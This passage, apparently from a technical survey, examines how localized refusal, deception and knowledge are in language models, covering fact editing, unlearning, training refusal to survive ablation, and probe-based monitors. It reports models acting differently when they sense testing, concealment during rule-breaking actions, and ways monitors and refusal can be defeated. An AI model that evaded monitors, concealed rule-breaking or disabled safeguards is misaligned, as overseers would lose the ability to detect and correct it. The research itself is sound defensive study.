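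Pandey's sets are small partly because the selection rule can never select more than $\sqrt{N}$ heads. The data do show how many of those heads two tasks share. In Merrill and Srivastava's study, the tested sizes double each time, so a result of 32 heads means only that 16 were too few. The set for GPT-OSS-20B reduced the sentence's probability by 75%, well past the target, so between 64 and 128 heads might have been enough.

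Plotting the effect against the number of heads avoids some of these problems. Huan and colleagues do this for lying, and Yang and colleagues do it for up to 30 heads, with random heads for comparison. Both use the same 8B Llama model and find that the first few heads have most of the effect. Together with the patching results in the 70B model, this is fairly strong evidence that instructed lying passes through a small number of heads. It is unclear whether those heads are specific to lying or would also matter for other tasks that require reversing an answer.

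The counts can't show whether lying is more localized than refusal, either. The 67 refusal heads in OLMo-3 were counted by their direct contributions to one direction, and none of the studies of lying counted heads that way. Measuring direct contributions could also identify different parts of the model than interventions do. In Llama 2 70B, the attention layers that contributed most directly to the answer were 45 to 75, far from the layers where Campbell and colleagues could switch the model from lying to honesty.

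These counts also leave out the MLP blocks. Pandey ablated single MLP blocks in Qwen2.5-72B and measured the gap between the scores for agreeing and disagreeing with a wrong user. Ablating any one of three late blocks shifted the gap by 2.2 to 4.7 but had little effect on the shared heads' output along the sycophancy direction. These blocks must influence the answer mostly by another route, so a small set of heads can be part of a much larger mechanism.

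## What localization means for editing and training

Several methods for correcting facts in a model are based on finding the parts that produce a behaviour and editing those. An edit can work well even when it is far from those parts, and location seems to matter most when the goal is to remove information for good. Developers can also train a model to spread a behaviour out or confine it to one place.

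### Editing facts where tracing finds them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. They first located each fact with causal tracing, the experiment described earlier that hides a prompt's subject with noise and then restores a few layers. Here they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and measured the share of the right answer's lost probability that returned:

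$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring the blocks around some layer raised it to 0.462, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.5.

The researchers then tried to make the model give a false answer instead. Their main editing method, ROME, makes a rank-1 change to the weights of a single MLP block. They repeated each edit at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, $q$, it achieved:

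$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}}$$

Facts with a high tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, as we would expect them to be if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

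These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because ROME almost always worked. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Better evidence comes from tests that added other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, but the tracing effect added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar with a second dataset, a second model and a second localization method. They were also similar for facts whose tracing effects fell within a few layers, where tracing should have been most likely to help.

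### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what another layer contributes. Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 9 to the score for "Boston" changes the answer, even though layer 18 still makes the same contribution. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some of them happen to store it. The researchers find this puzzling because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream.

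They also argue that tracing finds the activity that carries a fact through the model, while editing finds weights that can change the answer. Tracing was most informative when they made the editing task resemble it by training the model to give the right answer even when noise hid the subject, but it still added only about 3 points. The difference between tracing and editing is also a problem for studies that check a localization claim by editing the location they found, because a successful edit is weak evidence for the claim unless edits elsewhere fail.

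Tracing has been more useful for coarser choices. It drew attention to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others.

Later tests also give mixed results. The layer that tracing identifies can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with a third wording. Someone who wanted to edit the fact in a single layer would have no clear choice.

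A poor localization method doesn't seem to be the whole problem. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with two other methods, and all three identified largely the same layers as important. The weak match mentioned earlier, between tracing and editing in one of its models, arose because edits kept working beyond the layers with high scores. The close match in the other model doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-J result, because tracing could identify a good layer for facts in general without showing which layer is best for a particular fact.

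Finer localization may help an edit avoid side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits selected neurons and reports higher edit success than other methods that locate a fact before editing it. Methods based on causal tracing tended to disturb similar but unrelated facts, and these edits did so less. However, they also made the model's text somewhat less fluent.

The best place to intervene may lie outside the mechanism of interest. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had become less likely to refuse after training on long chains of reasoning. Removing weights that mattered for reasoning made these models refuse more, while removing a random 20% of weights had little effect. The researchers conclude that the training had masked refusal instead of deleting it, and they restored it by training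 small adapters on a few layers. The pruning test deliberately spared weights that scored highly on safety data, so it may have favoured refusal. But adding a safety reminder to the prompt also reduced harmful answers, which supports the idea that the models could still refuse.

### Removing knowledge for good

Unlearning removes specific knowledge, such as someone's private details, from a trained model while keeping everything else. Researchers still often use localization to choose which parts of the model to change. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), for example, averages causal tracing scores over 1,000 prompts and changes the layers with the largest effects. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well.

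The answer may depend on what counts as success. In the earlier example, the model no longer outputs "Seattle" after the edit at layer 6, but layer 18 still adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". If later training weakened the edit, the old answer would return. An edit in the wrong place can therefore pass a test of the model's answers without removing the information.

To test this, researchers need to know where the information is. If they used an attribution method to find it, the test would only show whether two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by planting the information themselves. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on the details of 1,200 invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups, assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, and let text about that group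 change only those weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove what the model had memorized about three groups and keep what it had memorized about the other three.

Existing methods mostly stopped the models from giving the details, but they changed the wrong weights, and the details could resurface. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true location, the method erased the information well, and the information was then hard to recover. This is the clearest case so far of localization helping.

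It is also an unusually favourable case. Training kept knowledge about the two sets of people in separate weights, so a method given the right location could remove one set with little risk to the other. Ordinary knowledge may overlap much more, as the earlier comparison of circuits across tasks suggests. The result shows that knowing the correct location helps, but it doesn't show that current methods can find it in an ordinary model.

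The planted details were also localized only to sets of individual weights. The researchers chose each 5% at random from throughout most of the network, and in the larger model each set contains hundreds of millions of weights. A search for the right layer or attention head would find nothing distinctive, even though each set is exactly defined.

Other work tries to find a better location in ordinary models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes *mechanistic unlearning*, which uses probes or patching to find the parts of a model that look up a fact, then trains only those parts. They are a more specific target than the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) more cautiously treats localization as one input in deciding where to intervene. That seems right given the evidence, since a method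 can still compare several candidate locations and keep the one that works.

### Spreading refusal over more directions

In many open models, ablating one direction stops most refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) calls such models "fail-open" because a partial failure of the refusal mechanism leads to harmful answers. Coalson and Hong tried to train models that keep refusing after part of that mechanism fails.

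Their method repeats three steps:

1. Search for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Ablate that direction and all the earlier ones, at every layer and token, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Because the old directions are unavailable, the model has to learn another way to refuse. The researchers ran ten rounds on each of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and kept the version of each that did best on separate harmful requests.

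The final models gave harmful answers to 1.6% of adversarial prompts, averaged over six ways of writing the prompts, compared with about 28% for the original models. The best existing defence reached 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The final models had a clearer advantage on harmless requests, complying with 88.5% of them, compared with 77.6% for that defence.

Average compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful still fell, from about 92% in the original models to 80%. The change ranged from a slight improvement in Qwen2.5-14B to a fall from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B. General ability hardly changed.

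The best evidence for redundancy comes from Llama 3 8B. Ablating all ten directions together raised harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, the researchers ablated only the latest direction in each round, so the model could keep relying on the earlier ones during training. Ablating its ten directions together raised harmful answers from 0% to 97%. Several directions in the comparison model could also cause refusals when added, so a test that only added directions would have missed most of this difference.

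The 1% result makes the model look more robust than it is, because it comes from ablating the same directions the model had trained without. A new search in the finished model found a single direction whose ablation raised the rate of harmful answers to 17%. That is far below the original model's 93%, but it shows why researchers should repeat the search after training. The count of ten directions is also overstated, since the last five were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that a direction can't capture.

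They also tested kinds of damage that the training did not include, such as removing individual weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Three of the four original models tested gave harmful answers at least 85% of the time after losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. The trained models lost about 19% before any of them reached that level. Redundancy across directions therefore seems to have produced some redundancy across weights.

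Another test controlled how the model's reply began. Harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7% on average, but Llama 3 8B, which had withstood the removal of all ten directions, still gave them more than 83% of the time. Its decision may have become redundant across directions but not across positions in the reply, so that it seldom changes once a reply has started. The other models did much better, so the training doesn't always leave this weakness.

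### Spreading refusal over more neurons

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to MLP neurons with a method they call distributed safety alignment. They score each neuron by how much removing it should weaken refusal, which they estimate with gradients as in attribution patching, using zero as the replacement value. They then train the model further to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones while the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons and a random 15% of the rest are switched off. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

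The table shows the number of harmful answers to 313 requests before and after this training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Strongest main neuron-removal test | 279 | 9 | 176 | 7 |
| Gradient-based test | 238 | 9 | 305 | 15 |
| Removing weights | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
| Ablating a refusal direction | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

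Qwen's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 74% to 81%, and after the strongest neuron-removal test it still answered every harmless request in the sample. So the low number of harmful answers isn't due to the model having stopped working or refusing everything.

Most of the fall from 279 to 9 doesn't depend on switching neurons off. Training on the same task without any disruption, or with only one of the two kinds, brought the number to between 21 and 38. At least 89% of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training. The disruption still helped, but this comparison doesn't support the claim that it was essential.

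The last row is the most important for localization. After training, removing the main refusal neurons did not stop Qwen from refusing, but ablating one direction still produced 289 harmful answers. This is likely because many more neurons now support refusal but still write to the same direction, as many heads do in OLMo-3. Xie and colleagues call the method "competitive" on this test, which is too generous for Qwen. Llama did much better, so the result also depends on the model.

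The method can also fail on other inputs. After neuron removal, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images as well as text, gave harmful answers to 231 of 313 requests with unsafe images, only slightly fewer than the 243 before training.

### Testing damage the model did not train against

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to refuse harmful requests with selected neurons switched off. On harmless requests, it keeps every neuron on and trains the model to match a frozen copy of the original. It used only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Across ten models, switching off neurons led to between 80 and 279 harmful answers out of 313 before training and between 1 and 44 afterwards.

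Their controls give much stronger evidence that the choice of neurons matters. The table shows harmful answers after neuron removal, again out of 313.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 253 | 236 | 260 |
| No neurons switched off | 220 | 120 | 225 |
| Random neurons switched off | 209 | 103 | 217 |
| Selected neurons switched off | 2 | 7 | 4 |

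Here, localization clearly helped researchers choose where to intervene. Unlike in fact editing, the training simulates the same kind of damage as the test, so the selected neurons are directly relevant to the outcome.

It is unclear why ordinary training did so much better in the study by Xie and colleagues. The two studies used different training data and settings, and ran these controls on different models. Their numbers also aren't fully comparable. For the original Gemma 7B, one reports 62 harmful answers under the strongest neuron-removal test and the other reports 210, although both report following the same earlier work.

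Ying and colleagues also tested some damage that they hadn't used in training. They selected neurons again after training, using a different method, so resistance to losing a fixed list of neurons wouldn't be enough to pass the test. In a separate test on four models, they used another published procedure that removes neurons in five rounds. On one test set, this procedure led to harmful answers to an average of about 96% of requests before Mask2Shield training and at most 6% after it.

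Removing more neurons from a trained Llama-3.2-1B also broke the model before it restored many harmful answers. With 5% of the scored neurons removed, it gave 18 harmful answers, and only 68% of its outputs were valid text. With 10% removed, none were valid. The training lowered Gemma 7B's score on school maths from 33% to 26% but raised some Qwen and Llama scores.

All these tests remove neurons. Ying and colleagues say they did not test interventions on directions, and the Qwen result above shows why this matters. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) remove the main safety neurons gradually during training, because removing them all at once would weaken the model and make refusal harder to relearn. In their tests on four models, this training also made refusal-direction ablation less effective and improved resistance to adversarial prompts. Neuron-based training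 can therefore protect against other kinds of damage, but researchers need to check this for each model.

Further training on harmful examples is a separate threat. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude it from their scope, and Ying and colleagues don't claim resistance to it. Training that rewards harmful answers can change every route to refusal at once, so a model with several routes could still lose all of them.

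### Confining a capability to one place

A developer may want a model to store dangerous knowledge in one known region, without redundant copies elsewhere, so that the developer can delete that region before releasing the model.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) tries to arrange this during training. The developer decides in advance which data should affect which parts of the network, and masks block the other updates. For individual weights, with $\theta_i$ as a weight, $L$ as the training loss on example $x$ and $\eta$ as the step size, the update is

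$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The mask $m_i(x)$ is 1 if example $x$ may change weight $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer reserves some neurons for a dangerous subject. Text about that subject updates only those neurons, other text updates the rest, and the developer later ablates the reserved neurons.

Blocking updates doesn't guarantee a clean separation, because the forward pass still uses the whole network. Other parts may come to depend on the reserved region and work badly without it. To limit this damage, *Gradient Routing* recommends planning for the ablation during training. It also recommends choosing a region that suits the way networks tend to learn. For language models, it used MLP neurons because earlier localization research had linked them to factual knowledge. Localization can therefore help in choosing where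 to put a capability, even when it is a poor guide to editing an existing one.

LACUNA extends the same kind of masking to individual weights in a seven-billion-parameter model. General ability after masked training stayed close to the original on most tests. The largest difference was about four percentage points on an easy science test, and the trend reversed on a harder version. Memory was a bigger obstacle, because every weight needs a mask. Boglioni and colleagues reduced memory use by packing up to 32 masks into one 32-bit number per weight. Masking doesn't save computation, because the method still calculates all the gradients before discarding the ones it blocks.

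The hardest requirement is probably labelling the data. In LACUNA, the researchers knew exactly which text described each invented person. A developer trying to confine dangerous chemistry to one region of a network would need to find the relevant text among trillions of words, and the rest of the network could learn the same material from any text the labels missed. Dangerous chemistry also overlaps heavily with ordinary chemistry. If the model learns most of the steps from harmless text, it may be able to work out the rest even after the region is removed. If the region also holds the shared knowledge, removing it makes the model worse at harmless chemistry.

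### Easier to change, for good or ill

Redundancy makes a mechanism harder to break, but also harder to correct. Suppose a model has three separate routes to refusal, any of which is enough. If someone disables one, the other two can still produce a refusal. But if a harmless medical question wrongly triggers all three, the model will still refuse to answer it after a developer corrects only one.

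The risk of a localized refusal mechanism therefore depends on who can edit the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter them, so a refusal mechanism with a single point of failure is a serious weakness. When users can only send prompts, they can't remove neurons or directions, and only the developer benefits directly from a mechanism that is easy to edit. Redundancy can still help in that case, as the results on adversarial prompts suggest, but the developer has to weigh that benefit against more wrongful refusals and a mechanism that is harder to correct.

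When a dangerous capability is concentrated in one region of a model, the developer can often get the benefit of that concentration without the risk by deleting the region before sharing the model. This works only if the region contains the capability. The developer should therefore test whether a small amount of further training brings the capability back, and compare the result with that of a model that never learned it.

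## What localization means for monitoring and audits

A monitor needs a readable signal that tracks the model's decision, but the decision itself can be distributed across many parts of the model. Suppose 1,000 attention heads each add 0.01 along the same direction when a request is harmful and nothing when it is harmless. Each head contributes little, but after the last one, the total along that direction is 10 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so a probe at that layer separates them perfectly.

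A monitor can also miss a compact mechanism. Suppose one head adds 1 along a deception direction whenever the model lies. In the probe's training data, every lie happens in role-play, which adds 1 along a second direction. A probe that gives each direction a weight of 0.5 and flags scores above 0.75 classifies this data perfectly. But a lie outside role-play scores only 0.5, the same as an honest answer in role-play, so the probe misses it.

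*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a small Qwen model. The probe also perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie came from a prompt with the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference instead of anything about deception.

A low score is ambiguous too. Barez and colleagues point out that the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to find it. More complex tools can also fail. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activity, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies concepts that they miss after fine-tuning. Linear probes could still tell apart five models with different hidden concepts, even when all five processed the same text. This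 suggests the information was there, although any other difference between the models would also have helped the probes.

### What a probe's reading depends on

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced which learned features raise a probe's score and which raise the score of the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the features that mattered only for a toxicity probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Ablating those that mattered only for the next word changed it every time, but moved the toxicity score by less than 1. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases.

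A probe can therefore detect a concept through features that hardly affect what the model writes next. Such a probe is useful for recognizing a toxic quotation in a user's message, but less useful for predicting what the model will do. The test covered only one word, so the same features could still affect later words.

A concept may be easier to read when it is concentrated in a few features. In layers where probes were more accurate, a few features tended to account for more of the probe's score. Measures of this concentration predicted probe accuracy well (rank correlation 0.91), while layer depth alone hardly did (0.08). The pattern was clearest for toxicity and weaker for truthfulness. But the features that account for a probe's score may not be the ones that determine the model's decision.

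Changing a readable signal also doesn't necessarily correct the behaviour. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes for factual errors to steer seven models, but the steering did not correct the errors in any of them. In models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as the probes did. The probes' main advantage was that they could flag errors before the model wrote anything. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found cases where the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it did not go together.

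### Testing lie probes on new kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested how lie detection depends on the training lies, the layer and the type of probe. The training lies were fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, from a sample of 1,000 examples. The test lies came from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench, and were of four kinds:

- **Identity:** the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
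- **Secret:** the model denies knowing the user's gender, which it has instructions to keep secret.
- **Wrong choice:** the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, such as helping to make a bioweapon.
- **Denial:** the model says it doesn't know how to do something dangerous when it does.

The main experiment used Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, and read activity from a single layer, either 20% or 66% of the way through the network. Every probe started from the layer's whole activity vector, so the study did not vary the number of units a probe reads.

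The seven types of probe included logistic regression, which learns a weighted sum of the activity, and a mean-difference probe, which uses the difference between average activity on lies and on truths. The two-direction probe first reduces the activity to one direction for truth and another for whether a statement is affirmative or negative. Repeated projection is the method described earlier for counting dimensions. The polynomial probe adds products of pairs of activity values.

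The last two probes read the model's activity after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in. The first was trained on the same lies as the earlier probes. The second, called the ceiling here, was trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half, so it estimates how well a probe could do with the right training examples.

The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer (AUROC). Guessing gives 0.5.

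| Test lies and layer | Logistic regression | Mean difference | Two directions | Repeated projection | Polynomial | Follow-up question | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, shallower | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Identity, deeper | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Secret, shallower | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Secret, deeper | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
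| Wrong choice, shallower | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Wrong choice, deeper | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denial, shallower | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Denial, deeper | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The best layer depended on the kind of lie. Most probes did better on identity at the deeper layer, but on wrong choices every probe except the ceiling did worse there. More complex probes helped little. The two-direction probe did best on secrets at the deeper layer, but the polynomial probe had no consistent advantage over logistic regression.

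The gap between the ceiling and the other probes suggests that the information is often readable, but that probes trained on other lies read from the wrong place. The ceiling may exaggerate this because it can use any difference between the lies and honest answers in a test set. In the denial set, for example, it could learn to recognize denials in general.

Most scores for denial are far below 0.5, so the probes consistently ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing the probe would turn a score of 0.14 into 0.86, but a developer would need labelled examples of this kind of lie to know to do this. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probes partly respond to confident, detailed claims, which are more common in the honest answers here.

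The kinds of lies added to the training data also mattered. With logistic regression at the shallower layer, exaggerations worked best for detecting identity lies, fabrications for wrong choices, and omissions for denials. For secrets, adding none of the three worked best. Adding a mixture of all three was not best for any kind of test lie at either layer.

In a comparison on Gemma 2 27B, replacing the activity vector with 131,072 learned features didn't clearly help. The average score over the seven probes rose from 0.66 to 0.67 for identity, stayed at 0.51 for wrong choices, and fell from 0.53 to 0.51 for secrets and from 0.46 to 0.42 for denials.

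The study tested only two depths and didn't test for statistical significance, so the small differences may be noise. It also doesn't show how localized lying is. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the repeated projection results fit a partly distributed representation, but that method counts the directions a probe can read, whether or not the model uses them.

Specialized probes may work better than a universal one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analysed 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers matched the probes to types after seeing the results. But in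 tests on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the baseline when the type was known in advance.

### Probes at Anthropic and Google

Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when harmful use is rare. Suppose 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a probe catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) therefore used probes as a low-compute first filter and sent uncertain cases to a language model.

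Anthropic has built a similar system to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of the model it guards. During a month of real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal. In about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, participants found one serious vulnerability, and no single method got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

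In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of adversarial attempts got past a probe that read every layer, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The every-layer probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading only one layer, from the middle of Gemini. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when asked to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed.

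The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 20 score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is −0.98, so a probe that flags averages above 0 misses the prompt, while one that uses the highest score catches it. Using highest scores instead of averages helped with long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues say jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remain only partly solved. Their methods also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

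The number of layers a monitor reads is weak evidence of how localized a decision is. If four layers carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them halves the noise, even if a single head produced the signal. The gain would be smaller in a real model because neighbouring layers share much of their activity. Anthropic's result shows that reading more layers improves detection, but it doesn't show that the decision is distributed across many layers.

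### White-box checks in system cards

Anthropic also examines models' internal activity before release and reports the results in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes experiments that use activation oracles, attribution graphs and learned features as practical tools for investigating the model.

The Opus 4.6 audit also used a method that turns activity into text, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which matters because the training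 rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

Anthropic published a wide-ranging alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which was released in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the system card, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and checked features linked to deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. The system flagged activity in the 99th percentile, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary. A threshold like this is useful for choosing transcripts to review, but it doesn't estimate how many contain deception.

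In one flagged case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label describes the kind of text that activates the feature, so this isn't evidence that the model felt guilty. *Section 4a* adds that features for concealment and breaking rules were often active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either. Anthropic similarly concluded in June that Claude Mythos 5 is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

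These checks can show that a model represents a fact without showing that the fact affects its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence connected this awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

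cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested will look safer in an audit than in use. To estimate the effect, researchers could suppress the relevant activity and compare the change in behaviour with the change from suppressing random directions.

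### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose a model deceives in 60 of 100 test cases, and an auditor suspects that 20 attention heads are responsible. When the auditor ablates 20 random heads, the model still deceives in 58 cases. The table shows three possible results of ablating the suspected heads instead.

| Pattern | Deceptive cases with the 20 ablated | Deceptive cases with only the 20 kept | Fall in arithmetic accuracy when ablated |
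|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and specific | 6 | 10 | 1 point |
| Sufficient but not necessary | 57 | 55 | 1 point |
| Diffuse scores | 56 | 4 | 2 points |

If the heads are necessary and specific, deception in these cases depends on them, and they are a good place to look for a signal to monitor. But the auditor can't conclude that the heads represent an intention to deceive. In a card game, they might track what the other player knows, which an honest player also needs to do. Honest play in the same game would therefore be a better control than arithmetic. The model could also deceive without these heads in other situations.

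If the heads are sufficient but not necessary for the behaviour, the model has at least one other way to produce it. A monitor that reads only these heads could miss deception produced another way, so a low reading is weak evidence of honesty. The auditor should search for the other routes and for a later layer where they converge.

Diffuse scores are the hardest to interpret because they can come from many heads contributing, noise, different heads contributing in different cases, or measuring the wrong kind of component. A monitor may still be effective when scores are diffuse.

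If an ablation doesn't change the model's answer, that doesn't show the suspected mechanism is absent. A backup mechanism may have taken over, or the replacement value may have preserved the signal. The ablation may also have made the behaviour less likely, but not by enough to change the answer. And if the model never deceives in the test cases, ablating a mechanism for deception can't reduce deception in those cases.

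The number of cases matters too. If an ablation changes none of $n$ decisions, the largest true rate of change that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an audit of 50 representative cases finds none decided by a given mechanism, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the share of cases that mechanism decides is 5.8%. The audit could therefore miss a mechanism that decides one case in 20, and it would provide little evidence about rarer situations.

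A null result is more convincing if the same procedure can find a mechanism known to be there. Researchers can train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then check whether auditors find the cause. In a test of this kind, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that automated auditors did better with text descriptions of the model's activity than without them. A procedure that works on a planted behaviour may still fail on one that arose naturally, but if it fails on the planted one, there is good reason to distrust its null results.

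### When the inputs or the model change

Input-dependent circuits show that a mechanism found on one set of inputs may not be the one the model uses on others. Part of the mechanism may still be the same across inputs. For the probes studied by Palit and colleagues, the features that best predicted probe scores appeared 6 to 21 times as often across prompts as random features. But recurring features don't necessarily represent the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably responded to the type of text.

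Further training can leave a mechanism in place while changing how the model uses it, as happened with the shared sycophancy heads in Llama 3.3. A monitor can also stop working even if the mechanism stays in the same heads. Suppose a probe flags readings above 0.6, and deception produces a signal of length 1 along the probe's direction. If an update rotates the signal by 60 degrees, the reading falls from 1 to 0.5 (cos 60°), and the probe misses it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats outdated monitors as a separate problem from accuracy on the original model. A classifier that reads only text doesn't rely on the model's internal directions, which is one reason to use it alongside a probe.

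Training pressure can weaken a monitor, because a model rewarded for low readings may learn to avoid detection instead of behaving better.

After each update, developers should test the probe on labelled examples from the new model, reset its threshold, and retrain it if it performs worse. If the safety case also relies on a localized mechanism, they need to repeat the ablations and random controls, because a working probe doesn't show that the same parts still control the behaviour.
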